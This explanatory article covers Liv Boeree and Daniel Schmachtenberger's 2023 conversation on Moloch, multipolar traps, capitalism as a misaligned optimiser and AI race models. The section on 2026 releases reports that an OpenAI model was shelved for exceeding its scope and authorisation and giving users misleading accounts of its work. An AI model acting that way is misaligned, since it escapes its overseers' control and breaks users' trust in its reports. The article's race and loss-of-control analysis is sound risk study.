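# "Misalignment, AI &amp; Moloch": Liv Boeree and Daniel Schmachtenberger's 2023 conversation on the AI race

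## The conversation, its speakers and the idea of Moloch

*Misalignment, AI & Moloch* is a 91-minute video conversation between Liv Boeree and Daniel Schmachtenberger about competition and artificial intelligence. Boeree published it on YouTube on 30 March 2023. The speakers use "Moloch" to mean competition in which each party makes a sensible choice but everyone ends up worse off. They argue that this competition already pushes the world economy toward results nobody wants, and that AI makes matters worse when companies build it under the same pressure.

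Boeree has since given the video a second title, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism*, and now describes it as the first episode of her podcast, Win-Win. She seems to have decided to count it as an episode later. The original description, which Schmachtenberger keeps on his website under *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, places the video in a series on game theory and Moloch and does not mention a podcast. In November 2023, Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with Boeree, still described Win-Win as "newly launched". Boeree added the audio version to the podcast feed as episode 00 in February 2025, two months before *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* reached number 40.

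Boeree studied physics and astrophysics at the University of Manchester and planned to do a doctorate. She had student debt, so she applied for television game shows to earn money and learned poker on one of them, as she told the physician Eric Topol in the interview *Liv Boeree*. She won a European Poker Tour championship and a World Series of Poker bracelet, retired from poker around 2019, and now works as a science communicator on game theory and catastrophic risk. Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, a research organisation that aims to improve public reasoning about global catastrophic risks and technology. Before that he co-founded the Neurohacker Collective, a supplements company. He was also a director of research and development there when he appeared on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 7*). Neither speaker came from an AI laboratory or an economics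 department, and their case rests more on game theory and history than on the technical details of AI.

The video appeared in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Two days after that release, on 16 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), in which Boeree discussed some of the same ideas. On 22 March the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Schmachtenberger returned to the subject on 17 May with the podcast host Nate Hagens, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023).

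### From a biblical idol to a problem in game theory

Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible. In Leviticus, God forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. On Clearer Thinking, Boeree described a war-obsessed cult whose members sacrificed their children to win wars. Leviticus doesn't give this motive, but her argument depends on it because she wants the story to show people giving up what they love most for a narrow goal.

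Allen Ginsberg turned Moloch into a figure of modern life in his poem "Howl", which he wrote in 1955. According to the journal Historical Materialism, Ginsberg's annotations trace the word to a Fritz Lang film and the image to drug-induced visions of the upper storeys of a San Francisco hotel. In the second part of the poem, he repeatedly addresses Moloch as money, armies, factories and governments. Queen Mary University of London's *Howl by Allen Ginsberg* treats the figure as a symbol for all the evils of capitalist society.

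The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, agreed that capitalism was a big piece of what Ginsberg had in mind but thought it did not quite fit. He asked a more general question: if everyone hates the way things are, who keeps them that way? His answer is that nobody does. He finds it useful to imagine society as a monster with a will of its own because this shows how little society resembles an agent. He describes a country in which every citizen must take painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects, or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen, including the rulers, might hate this arrangement, yet it could last indefinitely because no one can safely be the first to stop.

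Alexander called such situations multipolar traps, in which none of the many actors can stop alone without losing out. In his general account, people competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance get ahead, and the rest must follow or drop out. Once all have followed, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed.

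Boeree adopted the name and made Moloch more of a villain. The original description of the video calls Moloch "the God of unhealthy competition". She told Topol that "Moloch trap" is her term for what others more formally call a multipolar trap, and elsewhere she has included arms races, coordination problems and tragedies of the commons. She likes the personification because it gives people an enemy to rally against. Researchers have used the name too. *Moloch's Bargain*, an October 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, examines language models that compete for audiences. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* discusses the paper.

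### The fish farms

Alexander's best worked example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. He first used it in an essay against libertarianism, which he later reposted on Slate Star Codex as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), and he copied it into *Meditations on Moloch* with the same figures.

Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers the monthly profit of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1. If a thousand farms pollute, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. A filter that costs $300 a month to run removes all of a farm's waste. If every owner installs one, each farm earns $700 a month.

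Now suppose one owner, whom Alexander names Steve, switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999. Everyone else now earns $699. The others notice and begin to switch off their filters too.

| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm that filters | Profit of a farm that does not | Profit of the whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | none exist | $700,000 |
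| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | none exist | $0 | $0 |

The slide does not stop halfway because each owner gains by switching off the filter, whatever the other owners do. If *k* *other* farms run no filter, a farm earns 700 − *k* dollars with a filter and 999 − *k* without one. The difference is $299 for any *k*. Game theorists call a choice that is best whatever the others do a dominant strategy. The lake is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. In the two-player original, each prisoner does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither informs than if both do.

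Steve comes to regret it. Once more than 300 farms have stopped filtering, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they had when everyone filtered. So Steve proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and farms start to drop out again. A voluntary pact could still benefit its members without including every farm. If *c* farms filter and the rest pollute, each of the *c* earns *c* − 300 dollars, so members of any group larger than 300 earn more than they would if nobody filtered. But each member would earn even more by leaving the pact while the others kept filtering. In Alexander's solution, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who does not filter.

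Alexander offered the collapse of the Northern cod fishery off Canada as a real case, and blamed resistance to regulation. But the Canadian government had set catch limits since the 1970s, and they were too high, partly because its scientists overestimated the stock. Similarly, a king of the lake would need to know how much filtering the lake needs, as well as have the power to require it.

Other writers have challenged the assumptions behind the general claim. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander treats people as wholly selfish, and that if they were even slightly less so, 95 per cent instead of 100, decent behaviour could prevail. In the lake example, an owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other farms $999 between them, so he would keep it running if he valued a neighbour's dollar at even a third of his own. *Perfect Competition*, a later reply,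 grants that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one people compete on, but argues that real competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains in the world. Both replies accept the arithmetic but question how often the world resembles the lake, which anyone applying the idea to a particular industry has to judge case by case.

### Externalities, objectives and misalignment

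The $999 that each unfiltered farm costs its neighbours is an externality, a cost of someone's choice that falls on others. Slate Star Codex gives another example: a man sells his house to an incompetent wasp farmer. Both are happy with the deal, but the wasps sting the neighbours, who had no say in the sale.

An objective function is the quantity that a system is built or selected to increase. Engineers write one down when they train an AI system. For a program that recommends videos, it might be the number of minutes people spend watching. A fish farm has one in a looser sense. Its owner may care about clean water, but if the farms that make less money go out of business, the survivors will be those that put profit first, whatever their owners prefer.

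Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what the people affected by it value. AI researchers mostly use the word for a model that pursues something its developers did not intend. Boeree also applies it to incentives. On Clearer Thinking, she said that competition is healthy when each player's rewards are in line with the good of the whole, and unhealthy otherwise. She credits competition with much of human progress, and her examples of the healthy kind include the Olympic Games and the rival teams at the physics laboratory CERN that raced to find the Higgs boson. She says social media companies could in principle compete to educate people, but at present they compete to hold attention. She concedes that deciding what counts as good for the whole is a matter for moral philosophy.

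Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Most older arguments about misaligned AI concern systems at or beyond that level. Boeree and Schmachtenberger also apply the idea of misalignment to things that already exist.

### What holds the trap shut

The speakers' examples come early in the conversation, and Boeree has given most of them elsewhere too. The one closest to her is beauty filters. After running a photograph of herself through an Instagram filter, she noticed that she no longer liked the original. Prettier pictures get more likes, so anyone who wants a following has a reason to use the filters, and faces without them look worse by comparison. She guesses that most women would have refused at the start if they could have seen where it led. Pollution works as it does in the lake, with companies choosing the cheapest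 and dirtiest fuel because their rivals will. In an arms race, countries spend money on weapons that they would rather spend on their citizens, because a country that holds back is left exposed.

The speakers attribute each case to the parties' inability to trust one another or coordinate. Boeree uses doping in sport to illustrate the effect of mistrust. Suppose a clean athlete faces 30 rivals and thinks each has only a 5 per cent chance of cheating. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them cheats is about 79 per cent, and the athlete can easily conclude that the race is already unfair. Boeree therefore proposes better information, higher penalties for cheats, and some body that can oversee the players. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds binding commitments made in advance.

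Trust would be enough to solve some of these problems but not others. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, nobody gains from the shocks, so citizens would stop if they could assure one another that all would stop tomorrow. At the lake, an owner who trusts the other 999 completely still gains $299 by switching off the filter, and only a penalty, a binding contract or some concern for the neighbours will change that. An arms race may be of either kind. If two countries arm purely out of fear, inspections that let each see the other disarm could be enough, but if each would also like to be the only one with weapons, there must also be a penalty for cheating.

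Boeree's examples also differ in who is harmed. The fish farmers ruin themselves, and would all gain from a rule that bound them all. Packaging companies, which she described to Topol as caught in a Moloch trap over plastic waste, mostly harm other people. They may dislike the bad publicity, but a rule against cheap plastic could well leave them poorer. When the harm falls on outsiders, getting the competitors to cooperate is not enough, because they might cooperate to keep things as they are.

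At the thirteenth minute, the conversation turns to what Schmachtenberger calls the metacrisis, the many global catastrophic risks that grow together from shared causes. He and Boeree then discuss capitalism and claim that the world economy is a misaligned system. Near the hour mark they turn to AI, which they treat as the product of a race and as something that speeds up the harm the economy already does. The last eleven minutes cover other goals, cooperation on AI and a call to action. Schmachtenberger hopes for a "third attractor", his term for a stable future that is neither catastrophe nor authoritarian control.

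## The claim that the world economy is already misaligned

Between about minutes 28 and 58 of the conversation, Schmachtenberger and Boeree argue that the world economy already resembles the misaligned AI that people fear. Schmachtenberger makes the same argument in a later conversation with Nate Hagens, often in more detail. The argument has five steps.

1. Money buys almost any kind of power, including labour, land, weapons and influence, so people with very different aims all want more of it.
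2. They compete for it, because one party's gain makes its rivals less secure.
3. Those who push some of their costs onto others can sell more cheaply and grow faster. Those who pay in full lose business.
4. The prospect of profit sets intelligent people everywhere looking for new ways to turn nature, work and ideas into capital, and others copy whatever succeeds.
5. The whole therefore behaves like a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond any person's, that keeps itself going. Its objective function is to turn as much of the world as possible into capital.

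AI researchers call something that is useful for almost any purpose, such as energy or money, an instrumental goal. Even organizations as different as an army and a charity can both do more with a bigger budget. Shared instrumental goals could therefore move an economy in one direction even if nobody chose it. Schmachtenberger and Hagens discuss economic growth in these terms, and Schmachtenberger calls it a side effect of everyone pursuing their own narrow goals.

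His example of pushing costs onto others is the price of raw materials. A mining company charges for extraction plus a thin margin, but not for replacing the metal through recycling or keeping the pollution out of the environment. A company that paid for both would price itself out of the market, so "either everybody has to, or nobody can", which is the fish farm problem on a larger scale.

Schmachtenberger adds that public corporations have a legal duty to maximise profit, and that limited liability turns fines into a cost of doing business. This overstates the law. American courts give directors wide discretion over how to serve a company, and limited liability mainly protects shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. But shareholders keep the gains from a risky venture without bearing all of its losses, which is enough for his argument.

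The last step depends on Schmachtenberger's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, under which even a slime mould has some intelligence. He told Hagens that corporations, states and the world as a whole are "already a general autonomous superintelligence" that runs on human minds as well as computer chips. But a few minutes later he said they had not finished answering the question of whether the market is a superintelligence.

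### Bad people or a bad system

Schmachtenberger mostly blames the system. He told Hagens that some people knowingly wreck the environment or profit from slave labour, but that people with good intentions can do similar damage because their jobs are narrow. He imagines a world hunger agency whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they can also kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Officials who gave those harms full weight would feed fewer people and might lose their funding.

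*The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, an essay that compares capitalism to a misaligned AI, describes a case in which both answers seem right. Purdue Pharma played down the risk of addiction to its painkiller OxyContin, and the company and some of its executives pleaded guilty to crimes. But Purdue needed doctors to prescribe the drug and pharmacies to sell it. McKinsey consultants proposed paying distributors a rebate for each overdose by a patient they had sold it to. These people didn't have to conspire, because each had a reason to keep selling. Still, some doctors with the same incentives refused to prescribe the drug, so character must have made some difference.

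The speakers think that firms and states that restrain themselves alone will usually lose to those that do not. Schmachtenberger gave Hagens the example of a people who refuse to use the plough because they will not beat an ox all day. Their neighbours plough, grow more food, raise larger populations and eventually displace them. He said that China took over Tibet because it was stronger, and that this does not show which culture gave its people better lives. Restraint can last if it binds everyone. He interprets the Jewish Sabbath as a rule of this kind, because without it those who worked seven days a week would get ahead and the rest would have to follow.

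There are exceptions. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived. Boeree mentions Argentina, which chose not to build nuclear weapons, in Fin Moorhouse's interview with her for Hear This Idea, *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*. Restraint severely disadvantages a competitor only when its rivals are close and the advantage they gain is large.

### The paperclip maximizer

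In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI designed to manufacture paperclips. If it became powerful enough, it might turn the whole Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Even without hating anyone, it would have no reason to stop, because its only goal is to make more paperclips.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes, describes the problem more generally. When a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't count against the objective. If those other variables include clean air or human life, the result may be disastrous even though the system did exactly what its designers specified.

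The speakers' comparison works roughly as follows.

| | Paperclip maximizer | World economy, on the speakers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What it increases | Paperclips | Capital |
| What does the thinking | One AI | Everyone who works, invests or invents for gain |
| Where the goal came from | Its designers | Competition, which rewards those who accumulate capital |
| What it needs on the way | Energy, materials, computing power | Money, which is also the final goal |
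| What it sacrifices | Everything except paperclips | Whatever has no price |
| Why it is hard to stop | The AI resists | Competitors replace anyone who stops |

The third row fits another version of the story better than Bostrom's. According to *Outreach success intro to AI risk that has been successful*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that the original lesson was about an AI that came to pursue a seemingly arbitrary goal through its own internal workings, after its makers had given it a different one. Similarly, nobody designed the world economy to maximise capital. Schmachtenberger agrees that capitalism partly emerged without a plan, although people consciously made some of its institutions.

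The comparison is weakest in the first row. A paperclip maximizer achieves its goal whether or not anyone wants the paperclips, but money is worth having only because other people will give something for it. Most businesses have to offer something buyers want, which ties the pursuit of capital to human wishes, however imperfectly.

What buyers want can be bad for them. A reader of *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* commented that the market in OxyContin supplied exactly what addicted customers would pay for, and that the misalignment lay between people's desires and their own good. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that Adam Smith's "invisible hand" would work as a benevolent god if people were rational and wanted only what improved their lives, but that companies have learned to manufacture demand through advertising.

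### Firms, markets and superintelligence

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, rejects the comparison with companies. In a comment that Hear This Idea reproduces, he says that corporations "are not superintelligences" and are much stupider than the sum of their parts. A corporation can pursue only one top priority at a time, and its chief executive's job is mostly to repeat it. Companies also cannot copy themselves reliably, so a very well-run firm never spreads through the whole economy the way fitter COVID variants displaced others. He thinks corporations have power because they are large, can do many things in parallel and may never die.

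Some evidence supports him on size. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West examined more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees grows, which West attributes to bureaucracy.

But Schmachtenberger's claim concerns the whole economy. Prices coordinate firms in a market, so the firms don't have to meet or agree on a priority. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* illustrates this with windscreen wipers. Soviet planners could not work out how many replacements drivers needed, and wipers were so scarce that people stole them from parked cars. In a market, a shortage raises the price and manufacturers make more, without anyone having to know the total. *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* calls markets superintelligent because people produce more goods and services with them than they would unorganised.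 This is a low bar, since it shows that trade helps people produce things but leaves open whether a market can foresee danger or make a plan.

Branwen's point about copying applies to markets. Competition favours profit partly because unprofitable firms fail. If badly run firms can survive for decades, this pressure must be fairly weak, and owners have room to spend money on other things they value. But techniques are easier to copy than companies. Once a manufacturer finds a cheaper and dirtier process, its rivals can adopt it without copying the rest of the firm.

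The speakers' own idea of Moloch raises a deeper difficulty for the comparison between the economy and a single maximiser. When every fish farmer switches off the filter, the lake's total profit falls to zero. A single intelligence that owned the lake and cared only about capital would keep all the filters running. A multipolar trap is therefore a failure to maximise anything, including money. Schmachtenberger's remark that the system serves "the collection of all the narrow goals" describes this better than the comparison does. People may pursue profit intensely in thousands of places and still destroy a great deal of capital, as fishing fleets do when they wipe out the fish they live on.

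Boeree didn't defend the strong version of this claim when Moorhouse raised it. She told him that a corporation's incentives make it behave like a psychopath, with no conscience except its staff's, and that markets leave out any value that nobody has put a number on. Moorhouse then asked why companies had not ruined the world, and why no single company had taken it over. She answered that people coexist well with companies now but might not after another 50 years, and that people might already be in more trouble without regulation. She admitted she feels conflicted, because she enjoys her gadgets but thinks their prices don't reflect how fast people are using up oil and rare minerals, which she calls borrowing from the future.

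Moorhouse suggested that people may have been lucky, because the economy's clumsiness has protected them from the worst of its misalignment. Companies learn slowly, from crude signals such as quarterly profits, and become less efficient as they grow. Boeree agreed, and attributed many of these limits to human slowness and concern for status. She expects that AI systems made of many agents would not have these limits.

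### Living standards and unpriced damage

Most people's lives have become much longer and richer, whereas they should have become worse if the economy closely resembled a paperclip maximizer. Worldwide life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 now. Average income per person, after inflation, is more than ten times what it was in 1820.

*The benevolence of the butcher* accepts that one can think of a capitalist society as a collective superintelligence, but attributes the gains to self-interest, since making other people well off has been the best way to become well off oneself. This depends on the rich needing other people as workers and customers, which might change if AI replaced human labour.

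Life expectancy is better evidence than income. Income mostly measures what people pay for, so a system that maximised capital would raise it anyway, and Schmachtenberger points out that war and addiction can raise it too. Much of the improvement in life expectancy came from sewers, clean water and vaccination, which governments largely organised or paid for. That improvement is therefore evidence against the claim that society as a whole serves only capital, but weaker evidence about what markets would do alone.

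Schmachtenberger accepts that antibiotics and lower infant mortality are real progress, but he tells Hagens that the usual story leaves out those harmed by that progress, including extinct species and indigenous peoples whose cultures were destroyed. Hagens adds that the gains relied on fossil fuels and minerals that people can use only once. Schmachtenberger also warns that environmental tipping points could undo the gains even for those who now enjoy them. A long record of improvement can't refute this prediction, because people can live well while depleting what they depend on, until it runs out.

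He goes further and says that the market would collapse "as we understand it" if people had to pay the real cost of things. Carbon dioxide offers a partial test. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne emitted does about $190 of damage. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels and industry, which puts the annual damage at about $7 trillion, or some 6 per cent of world output. At that rate, the charge for burning a tonne of coal would be several times the coal's usual price. Charging for all emissions this way would close most coal plants and make many goods more expensive, but markets in general could survive it. However, the estimate covers only one pollutant, and nobody has a reliable price for other kinds of damage, such as the loss of a species.

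It also doesn't follow that another system would do better. A commenter in *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety* makes this point about calling capitalism a "misaligned superhuman optimizer". The Soviet Union had little private capital, but its irrigation projects still drained most of the Aral Sea. Schmachtenberger agrees that communism and feudalism caused many of the same harms. If so, the harmful objective function cannot simply be capital. Pursuing output targets or military strength can have similar effects.

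### Laws, taxes and elections

Taxes can change what is profitable for a company. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and each tonne does $60 of damage to the neighbours. Removing the first tonne costs the owner $1, the second $2, and so on. With no tax, the owner removes nothing. With a tax of $30 a tonne, the owner removes 30 tonnes, because removing the 31st would cost more than the tax. With a tax of $60, the owner removes 60 tonnes, and removing any more would cost more than the damage it prevents. The owner cares only about profit in all three cases. Economists call such charges Pigouvian taxes, and liability law can work similarly by making companies pay for the harm they cause.

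Elections further widen the economy's objective. In the rich countries of the OECD, governments spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social support. A system that served only capital would have little reason to support retirees. Voters want this support, and governments that took it away would risk losing office.

Boeree told Moorhouse that regulating casinos and polluters has helped, though imperfectly. Schmachtenberger said that a state can protect its forests because its police are stronger than any logging company. He thinks this approach fails between states because no world government can force them all to comply, and each hesitates to regulate because economic growth pays for its military. Companies can also influence the people who regulate them. The official who led the US drug regulator's approval of OxyContin later went to work for Purdue.

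His more fundamental objection is that no list of measures is complete. A powerful optimiser told to increase national income while reducing inequality and carbon emissions could still damage something nobody had thought to include. This is Russell's problem again, and it is more serious for an AI that acts quickly and irreversibly than for an economy, where people can notice a harm and pass a law against it, as long as the harm is reversible and they still have the power to act.

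Cooperation between states can also work. Boeree cites the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. This was easier than addressing climate change because relatively few companies made the gases and they could develop substitutes. The speakers' description of the economy therefore fits best where damage crosses borders and the alternatives are expensive, and worst where one government can tax the damage and voters want it to.

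### Moloch as a substitute for capitalism

In May 2023 the sociologist Mark Carrigan complained in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...* that people worried about AGI avoid discussing capitalism and invoke Moloch instead of analysing the economy. He was criticizing the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Moloch was tricking people into an AI race. Carrigan thought Tegmark sometimes used "Moloch" as a synonym for capitalist competition and sometimes as if it were a real force. He found this strange in someone so committed to reason, and asked whether readers had seen other examples.

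Boeree and Schmachtenberger discuss capitalism, so the complaint that people who worry about AI refuse to do so fits them poorly. They gave capitalism a chapter of its own, "Capitalism & Moloch", and Boeree later put the word in the video's title. She told Moorhouse that Moloch is not a real demon and has no agency. With Hagens, Schmachtenberger discussed whether capitalism began with private property, currency, lending or banks. The complaint doesn't hold for everyone else who worries about AI either. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* connects the danger directly to employers' wish for workers who need no wages.

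A milder form of Carrigan's complaint does apply. Schmachtenberger traces the trouble to narrow goals, which he finds in every large society, so he says less about what is peculiar to capitalism, especially who owns things and who gains from them. The idea of Moloch also implies that everyone is trapped and nobody wants the result, which is often untrue of owners.

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives an example where this matters. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The managers are in a Moloch trap if rival practices would otherwise put them out of business, but not if they just want the extra profit.

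## How competition drives AI, and how AI adds to other dangers

Boeree and Schmachtenberger make two claims about AI, and either could be true without the other. The first is that developers race because whoever holds back loses. The second is that AI already speeds up existing harms, well before anyone builds an AGI, because it improves other technologies and serves any purpose someone has an incentive to pursue.

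### Why rivals have to adopt a useful technology

Schmachtenberger and Hagens discussed the people who refused to plough. Schmachtenberger generalized from their example that a technology that gives its users a competitive advantage "becomes obligate", because anyone who doesn't use it or something comparable loses.

He thinks the same thing is happening with AI, only much faster. One company releases a language model, and its rivals release their own. Once other businesses build products on top of these models, it is very hard to go back. He told Hagens that GPT-3 had gained 100 million users in about six weeks. He presumably meant ChatGPT, which took about two months by the usual estimate.

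Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described in Time in 2023 a common argument that even people who fear AI should build it, because if a careful laboratory pauses, the future may be in the hands of a reckless one. Grace disputes this argument.

The rule has exceptions. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries barely pursue genetic modification of humans, though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. China imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. AI is probably closer to the plough than to either of these cases, because an AI company can win customers within weeks, whereas a country would wait decades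 for any advantage from modified children.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to calculate how much safety competing teams would give up to be first.

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
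- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, an average loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is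 therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

When μ and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, each can expect a payoff of 1/4. Each could expect 1/2 if both took full precautions, so they harm themselves in the same way as the fish farmers.

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1, including cases where teams know more.

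| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. But knowing more is not always worse. At the lower enmity, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. The finding that ignorance is safest seems to count against Boeree's view that better information helps competitors out of a trap, but the teams in the model learn about one another's capabilities, not their precautions. Letting teams inspect one another's precautions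 could still help, because it would make an agreement on safety easier to enforce.

The model also leaves out a choice. Teams decide how carefully to build an AI, but they can't decide not to build one.

### When a rushed AI also harms its builder

Grace lets players refrain from racing. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. A player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and one who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, a loss of 10 units for each player. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

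| Who builds | No chance of doom | 50% chance | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | 9, −10 | −1, −10 | −11, −10 |
| Both | −1, −1 | −6, −6 | −11, −11 |

If there is no chance of doom, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and each player does better by building, whatever the other does. If doom is certain, neither has a reason to build. At 50 per cent, each player does best to copy the other. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by refraining, so A builds too. If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and −1 by building, so A also refrains. With her payoffs, copying is best when the chance of doom is between 45 and 90 per cent.

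In the copying game, two players who both refrain have no reason to change their minds, so they mainly need to assure each other that neither will build. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes an international race to superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, a race towards it would make both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Grace with the point and criticizes most public discussion for still assuming a prisoner's dilemma.

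The result depends heavily on the numbers, which Grace says she made up. She says the median machine learning researcher in surveys puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which is far below 45 per cent and would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. But extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. If each player lost 100 units in an extinction, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 per cent, which is within the researchers' range.

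The players may also disagree about the danger, and one confident developer can then be enough to start a race that the others would rather avoid. Suppose that, with Grace's original payoffs, A puts the chance of doom at 5 per cent and B puts it at 50. A builds regardless. B knows this, so B does better to build too, despite thinking the race is a terrible idea.

Grace also argues that safety research can be worthwhile even if the rival is certain to race, because it can make the rival's AI safer too. In one of her examples, an unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the benefit of a player's safety work reaches the rival. The player still does best to work entirely on safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of coming first.

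Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that AI companies say they are racing and behave accordingly, but denies that this makes going fast good for them, even from a selfish point of view. Her argument answers the claim that racing is always the sensible choice, but companies can still race by mistake. It also applies only where the harm reaches the company building the AI. A company that profits from AI-written disinformation may never suffer the harm it causes, as in the fish farm problem.

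### Releases and delays in 2026

AI companies' conduct in autumn 2026 partly supports the race argument. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google still had not released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. Google's best model ranked tenth on a well-known index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Meta's head of AI mocked it, writing "gemini who?" By 18 November, Google had released four models in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis wrote in a headline that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence", and ranked the newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third. Google clearly felt pressure to catch up, but it was able to do so, and a delay of a few months was not fatal for such a rich company.

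In the same period, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and criticised how it reported its work to users. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had separately paused development of highly capable models while it examined its safeguards.

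Under a strict version of the race argument, no company would do this alone. But cancelling the release probably did OpenAI little harm, since it had released GPT-6 Astra that month and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that exceeds its instructions and gives a misleading account of what it did is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety one. The pause in development is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI could lose its place among the leaders. But the pause came in the month when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls for slower development, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted, so OpenAI may have expected its rivals to slow down too.

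### The metacrisis

The claim about existing harms depends on Schmachtenberger's account of the metacrisis, which he gives Boeree before they discuss AI in any detail. Earlier civilisations cut down their forests, exhausted their soil and collapsed, but the damage was local. He told Hagens that industrial technology changed this by making people powerful enough, for the first time, to harm the whole biosphere. Nuclear weapons then made it possible to destroy civilisation within hours.

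In his account, the great powers avoided another world war after 1945 through nuclear deterrence, international institutions, trade and rapid growth. Countries that depended on one another's goods had more to lose from fighting, and in a growing economy they could get richer without seizing land. But growth used up natural resources and filled the environment with waste. Trade left every country dependent on long supply chains, so a failure in one place could spread to many others. Deterrence worked best between two superpowers with a weapon that few others could make, and works less well when dangerous technology is available to many groups, some of which are hard to identify or have little to lose.

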